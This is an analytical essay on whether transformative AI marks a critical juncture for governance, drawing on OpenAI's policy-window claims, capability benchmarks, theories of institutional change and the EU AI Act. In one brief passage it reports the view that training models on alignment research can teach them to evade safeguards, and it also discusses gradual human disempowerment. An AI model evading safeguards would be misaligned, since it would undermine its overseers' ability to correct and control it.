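Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, make the objection about democracy more directly. They read 31 texts about AI, mostly by prominent technology commentators in the year after ChatGPT came out, and argue that calls for urgent action leave less room for slow collective decisions and give power to whoever seems best placed to respond, often the technology companies. They also thought commentators were exaggerating the pace of progress, which looks less convincing now, but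 their objection about democracy does not depend on that claim because a real emergency also concentrates power.

### OpenAI's policy window

OpenAI made its own version of the claim on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, describes a closing window in which to establish durable safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it (Lehane, 2026). He asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned.

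A policy window is a brief period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of being adopted. The term implies less than "critical juncture" does, because a legislature can adopt a proposal and repeal it two years later. Lehane wanted both a policy window and a lasting result.

OpenAI has an obvious interest here, because a company that helps write an early law may get a milder one than it would after a disaster. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* accuses the company of proposing ideas it had earlier helped to defeat in California, and of lobbying to weaken the EU AI Act. In April, Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* that other critics called OpenAI's proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". An earlier OpenAI statement, *AI progress and recommendations*,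 had suggested that AI at roughly its capabilities then would spread like other technologies, and that conventional policy tools would work well enough.

Lehane admits part of the change, writing that OpenAI now supports some bills it had not endorsed before, and he gives the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. The national rules he asks for would apply to a handful of leading laboratories, including OpenAI.

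These facts are a good reason to read OpenAI's draft legislation carefully, but they don't show that the window is wide open or will stay open. People without a model to sell make the same argument. In New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the world had decades to respond to climate change and might not have as long with AI. Yann LeCun, who dismissed such fears in the same article, was then chief AI scientist at Meta, so if a commercial interest were enough to reject a view, his would have to be rejected too.

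What happened in the previous policy window is better evidence than anyone's motives. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that the window in the two years after ChatGPT had been too small for the ambitions of safety advocates. California's main safety bill had failed and left an organised opposition, and President Biden's executive order was in danger. Advocates had relied on the threat of AI-designed pathogens, and they lost credibility when evidence suggested that the risk at the time was limited, which Leicht compares to the boy who cried wolf. The government institutes that test AI did better because they built expertise without burdening anyone who might fight back.

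Leicht also judged early. By September 2026, Lehane could list state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that OpenAI had supported. The earlier campaign may have helped them pass, or they may have passed because the technology improved and alarmed people. Either way, a new window had opened within two years of Leicht's verdict, which is a reason to doubt claims that the current window is the last.

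### Acting without knowing

Peter Barnett of MIRI makes a technical version of the closing-window argument that looks ahead rather than relying on hindsight. In *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, he asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He identifies fifteen ways this could happen and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse.

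One of the five is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A laboratory may need 10,000 or more specialised chips to train a frontier model, but can run it on a few. A leading open model's files take up about a terabyte and are easy to copy, so no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Another is progress in algorithms, which reduces the computing power needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. If this progress continues, controls on large data centres will eventually stop working.

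Barnett argues that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and that governments may find out only after passing it. He therefore wants them to act early with measures he considers fairly cheap, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Because chips spread and algorithms improve steadily, much of what he describes is a tipping point rather than a critical juncture by Capoccia and Kelemen's standards, but governments could still pass the point of no return.

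The weakness of this argument is that someone could have made it in 2016 and could make it again in 2036, because an unknown deadline could always be tomorrow. It needs some estimate of the danger, of the downsides of acting, and of how much governments would learn by waiting, a question Barnett treats rather briefly.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would cause a $200 billion loss if the government took no precaution. The expected loss is $4 billion. The government can take a precaution now, which removes the danger entirely, or wait a year. If the danger is real, there is a 20 percent chance that by then it will be too late. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, in billions of dollars, for an expensive precaution and a cheap one.

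| Choice | Precaution costs $3 billion | Precaution costs $0.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Never act | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the danger is real, act only if it is | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, act anyway | 3.80 | 1.10 |

If a year of research would settle whether the danger is real, waiting is far better than buying the expensive precaution now, because the government will probably save its $3 billion. If the government would learn nothing from the research, it should buy the precaution at once. Anyone who compares only acting now with never acting will overlook the option of waiting and buy it in both cases. The cheap precaution is worth taking immediately either way.

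The disagreement is largely about whether evidence will arrive in time. Barnett thinks it may not. Watney gives a good example of evidence that did arrive. Two or three years ago, he writes, the consensus in AI safety was that developers should train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now that they should not, because the same material can teach models to evade safeguards. A law requiring the practice would have been a mistake.

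Watney proposes preparing for a sudden political opening without trying to predict when it will come. He wants draft laws ready, technically competent people in government, and institutions that can change course as the facts change. One example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses AI models, which he says could do its job properly for about $84 million a year. He was recruiting for his team when he wrote this, so he had an interest too. But his plan doesn't require AI to be a critical juncture, and if no opening comes, the government will still have a competent testing agency.

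The table also shows how urgency can become inflated. If someone replaces the $200 billion with the extinction of humanity, the expected loss becomes so large that even a tiny probability justifies almost any precaution, including some that would do great harm if the danger were not real. The calculation then depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. A government would do better to ask what harm each precaution would do, whether it could reverse the precaution, and who would gain power while it is in place.

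## Evidence from AI's progress and the laws made for it

How long a government can safely wait depends partly on how suddenly AI's effects arrive. Critics who call AI's change continuous argue that each model is a little better than the last, companies adopt AI one task at a time, and legislatures adjust a few rules a year, so no short period is decisive.

This objection combines three claims, about what AI can do, how much people use it, and how institutions respond. Each could be true without the others. AI could improve smoothly while a legislature settles the rules for it in one month, or it could improve suddenly while the law stays the same. Since a critical juncture is a period in an institution's history, only the claim about institutions directly contradicts the view that transformative AI is one.

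### Steady progress and sudden thresholds

The best evidence for smooth progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. It uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Because the scale has no natural zero, Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

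In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has since risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that this was above the earlier trend. The best reasoning model scored 137 in September 2024, and adding 14 points a year gives about 167 for November 2026. Fable 5.2 therefore arrived roughly six months early, which may be the start of faster progress but is hardly a break with the past.

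Progress on the Remote Labor Index looks much less smooth. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, run at high effort, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

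Part of the rise came from giving the models better support. When an earlier model, Fable 5, reached 16.1 percent in July, the testers had added a second agent that acted as a demanding client and kept sending the work back, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so the 41.3 percent score can't be read as a share of all freelance work.

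Even so, the two indices are compatible, because a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in success. Item response theory describes the chance of passing a test with an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d) / s))

Here a is a model's ability, d is the ability at which a model succeeds half the time, and s sets how gradual the curve is. Suppose a typical freelance project has d = 176 and s = 7 on Epoch's scale. The table compares this curve with the real results.

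| Date | Best score on Epoch's index | Projects completed | Projects the curve predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 150 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| July 2026 | 162 | 16.1% | about 13% |
| November 2026 | 174 | 41.3% | 43% |

A curve with two constants chosen to fit three points will match almost any rising series, so the agreement is weak evidence. But the curve does show how a threshold can turn steady progress into sudden change. If ability starts at 136 and rises by 14 points a year, the success rate goes from 0.3 percent to 2.4, then 15, 57 and 91 percent. A freelancer would notice almost nothing in the first year and an upheaval in the third.

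Computer security has a threshold of this kind. When a software company fixes a flaw, attackers can study the fix to work out what the flaw was, then attack people who haven't updated yet. Bogaart and her co-authors describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, did this for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. Companies can publish fixes openly as long as most users update before attackers finish. Even if models improve gradually, this stops being safe once attackers are reliably faster.

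Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, reject altogether the view that AI progresses smoothly. They borrow from evolutionary biology the concept of punctuated equilibrium, the idea that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. They divide AI's history since 1943 into five eras, and the latest era into four epochs, with boundaries at events such as the release of ChatGPT.

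They count Epoch's data as support because an earlier analysis found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. But AI was already improving before then, and faster improvement is not the same as a sudden jump. One of their turning points was barely a gain in capability. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 erased $589 billion in market value, yet it scored 140 on Epoch's index, three points below a model OpenAI had released a month before. Investors were reacting largely to how cheap it was.

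Baciak and colleagues also drew their periods in retrospect, which is much easier than recognising a turning point at the time. They do propose a test for doing that, which measures how evenly use is spread across AI systems with the formula H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each system's share. The test registers a transition when H rises faster than a critical rate. They leave calibration to future work, so nobody can apply the test yet. It would also miss some obvious cases. If four systems with equal shares give way to one with 97 percent and three with 1 percent each, the test registers no transition because H falls from 1.39 to 0.17.

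### Slow adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capabilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They think institutions need serious reform, and they ask whether drug testing could be made faster without losing its purpose. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as both normal and transformative.

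Tests at Epoch support them on the gap between how models perform on benchmarks and how they perform at jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models scored 65 percent on average. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

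There is also some evidence from an actual market. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. These changes look gradual, but the data end before the best agents could complete more than about 4 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. They are therefore a poor guide to a market in which agents can complete two-fifths of such projects.

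Slow adoption would not rule out a critical juncture. Electricity took decades to spread, yet some early choices lasted. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 hertz, while Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. The period of choice ended before most Japanese homes had electric light. Japan still has both frequencies, so after the 2011 earthquake the west of the country could send only limited power to the east.

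Slow change can also be irreversible, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People exercise some of their influence over society deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The rest comes from being needed, since a government depends on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. The Black Death increased this second kind of influence by making workers scarce, whereas AI that did most jobs would reduce it.

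Jedlička's reply that people would notice and fight back is weaker here than it first appears, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. People could lose their means of resistance just as they gained more reasons to use it. However, the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues depends on organisations continuing to replace people even in important roles, and Kapoor and colleagues give good reasons to expect that to be slow and contested. Neither group can settle this from data about 2026. But the continuity objection is a poor reason to relax, because if Kulveit's group is right, AI could change society permanently without any critical juncture, and governments would never face a deadline that forced them to act.

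### How institutions change without a break

The strongest version of the continuity objection comes from within historical institutionalism. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued that scholars relied too heavily on a picture of long stability interrupted by brief upheavals. Many small additions and reinterpretations can also transform institutions, a process called gradual institutional change. James Mahoney and Thelen developed the argument in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). Three of the processes they describe matter for AI.

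- Layering adds new rules to old ones without removing them. A government that introduces private pension accounts beside a public pension may find, decades later, that most wealthy voters have stopped caring about the public one.
- Conversion uses existing rules for a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 against business monopolies, and American courts soon applied it to trade unions.
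- Drift leaves the rules alone while the world changes around them. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 into the 2020s, and inflation steadily reduced what it could buy.

Mahoney and Thelen also predict when to expect each process. If opponents can block changes to a rule, layering tends to occur when the rule leaves little room for interpretation, and drift is more likely when it leaves a lot. Conversion is more likely when the rule is vague and opponents can't block much. In the European Union, a new law normally needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and most governments, so many people can block a change. Under this theory, we would therefore expect layering and drift there.

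### The EU's AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Ronit Justo-Hanani, in a 2022 article on the politics of the reform, treated the proposal as incremental. Gikay, in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK’s incrementalism*, calls Britain's approach incremental and the EU's regulation comprehensive. Both descriptions of the Act are defensible, because it covers the whole economy at once but relies on methods the EU had long used to regulate products. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, cites Marco Almada and Anca Radu, who argue that product safety law is too limited a model for protecting fundamental rights. Using product safety law for this new purpose looks like conversion.

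The proposal regulated AI by its use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict obligations and a spam filter would not. This left out general-purpose models, which can do both jobs and thousands of others. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, points out that people spotted the gap well before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The Future of Life Institute, where he works, raised it in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the governments' negotiations, suggested treating such models separately, and France developed the idea in 2022. The governments agreed on some obligations in early December 2022, too soon after ChatGPT's release for it to have been the main cause.

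ChatGPT probably made the rules stricter. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed a tiered system for these models, and the final deal in December kept it. Every provider must supply technical documentation and a copyright policy, though open-source models have lighter duties. Companies with the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. Uuk sees this as successful adaptation. He helped shape these provisions, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the dates support his claim that ChatGPT did not reveal the problem.

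The outcome was still uncertain shortly before the deal. In November 2023 Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, wanted companies to regulate such models themselves through codes of conduct. The three countries had a worked-out alternative weeks before negotiators made the final choice, which is the kind of evidence Capoccia and Kelemen ask for.

The evidence about ideas points the other way. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied how the European Parliament's documents described AI between 2020 and 2024. According to a summary of their work by the German research institute CAIS, *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the description hardly changed, even after ChatGPT. Throughout, the Parliament treated AI as something governments could manage through coordinated regulation. If a juncture requires somebody to win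 an argument about what kind of crisis has arrived, as in Blyth's theory, the Parliament's documents show little sign of a juncture. Members added strict new rules while keeping the view of AI they already held. The study doesn't cover national governments, though, which nearly blocked the rules.

The Act became law in 2024, and the EU soon began to loosen it. Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warned that a turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk AI were due to begin. The Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people. The European Conservative's *Regulate, Panic, Rewrite,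 Repeat* treats the Omnibus as proof that Brussels legislates too fast and repairs the damage later. But the EU postponed the duties without repealing them and added a prohibition, which is fairly typical layering.

A delay can nevertheless have lasting effects. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design, so each postponement lets more systems qualify for the exemption. Drift is also possible, because the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, dangerous models could fall below that threshold without any change to the law. The Commission can change the threshold, so this would happen only if it neglected to do so as the technology improved.

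Layering therefore describes the high-risk rules best. The rules for general-purpose models are a better candidate for a critical juncture, which would centre on the last weeks of 2023. If the EU keeps postponing the high-risk duties and then drops them, historians may describe that part of the Act as a near miss, in which strict regulation almost happened.

Researchers can already use negotiating records and interviews with the people involved to investigate how close the governments came to choosing self-regulation, and they can see which rules companies obey. They can't yet see a legacy, because the Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules only since 2 August 2026. Good evidence of a legacy would be a large fine that survives in court, or companies that have paid to comply defending the rules against competitors that haven't. A second postponement in 2027 would be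 evidence against a legacy for the high-risk duties, but would leave the general-purpose rules unchanged.

### Laws in the United States and China

If AI is pushing institutions apart, as Nagar and Eaves expect, its effects should also be visible across countries. Anu Bradford, whose work Crum discusses, distinguishes a market-driven American model of digital regulation, a state-centred Chinese one and a rights-based European one. China's 2023 measures on generative AI fit her description. They require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment.

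American states have concentrated on the companies with the most capable models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require these reports within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws imposes duties like the EU's on software that screens job applicants.

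These responses differ between countries, as Boas's test requires, but the EU and the American states now ask frontier companies for several of the same things, including incident reports. Crum expects some convergence of this sort because regulators who are unsure what works will copy what seems to succeed elsewhere. This convergence is closer to what Nagar and Eaves predicted for a slow technology than for a fast one.

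Many of the remaining differences are also older than the technology. China controlled what people could publish online long before chatbots, and the EU was regulating the safety of toys and machinery in the 1980s. A difference between their AI laws in 2026 may be the old difference applied to a new subject. To show that AI made them diverge, a researcher would have to find that their institutions differed more in, say, 2040 than in 2020, and that the difference had grown more in AI law than in areas of law that AI had barely affected.
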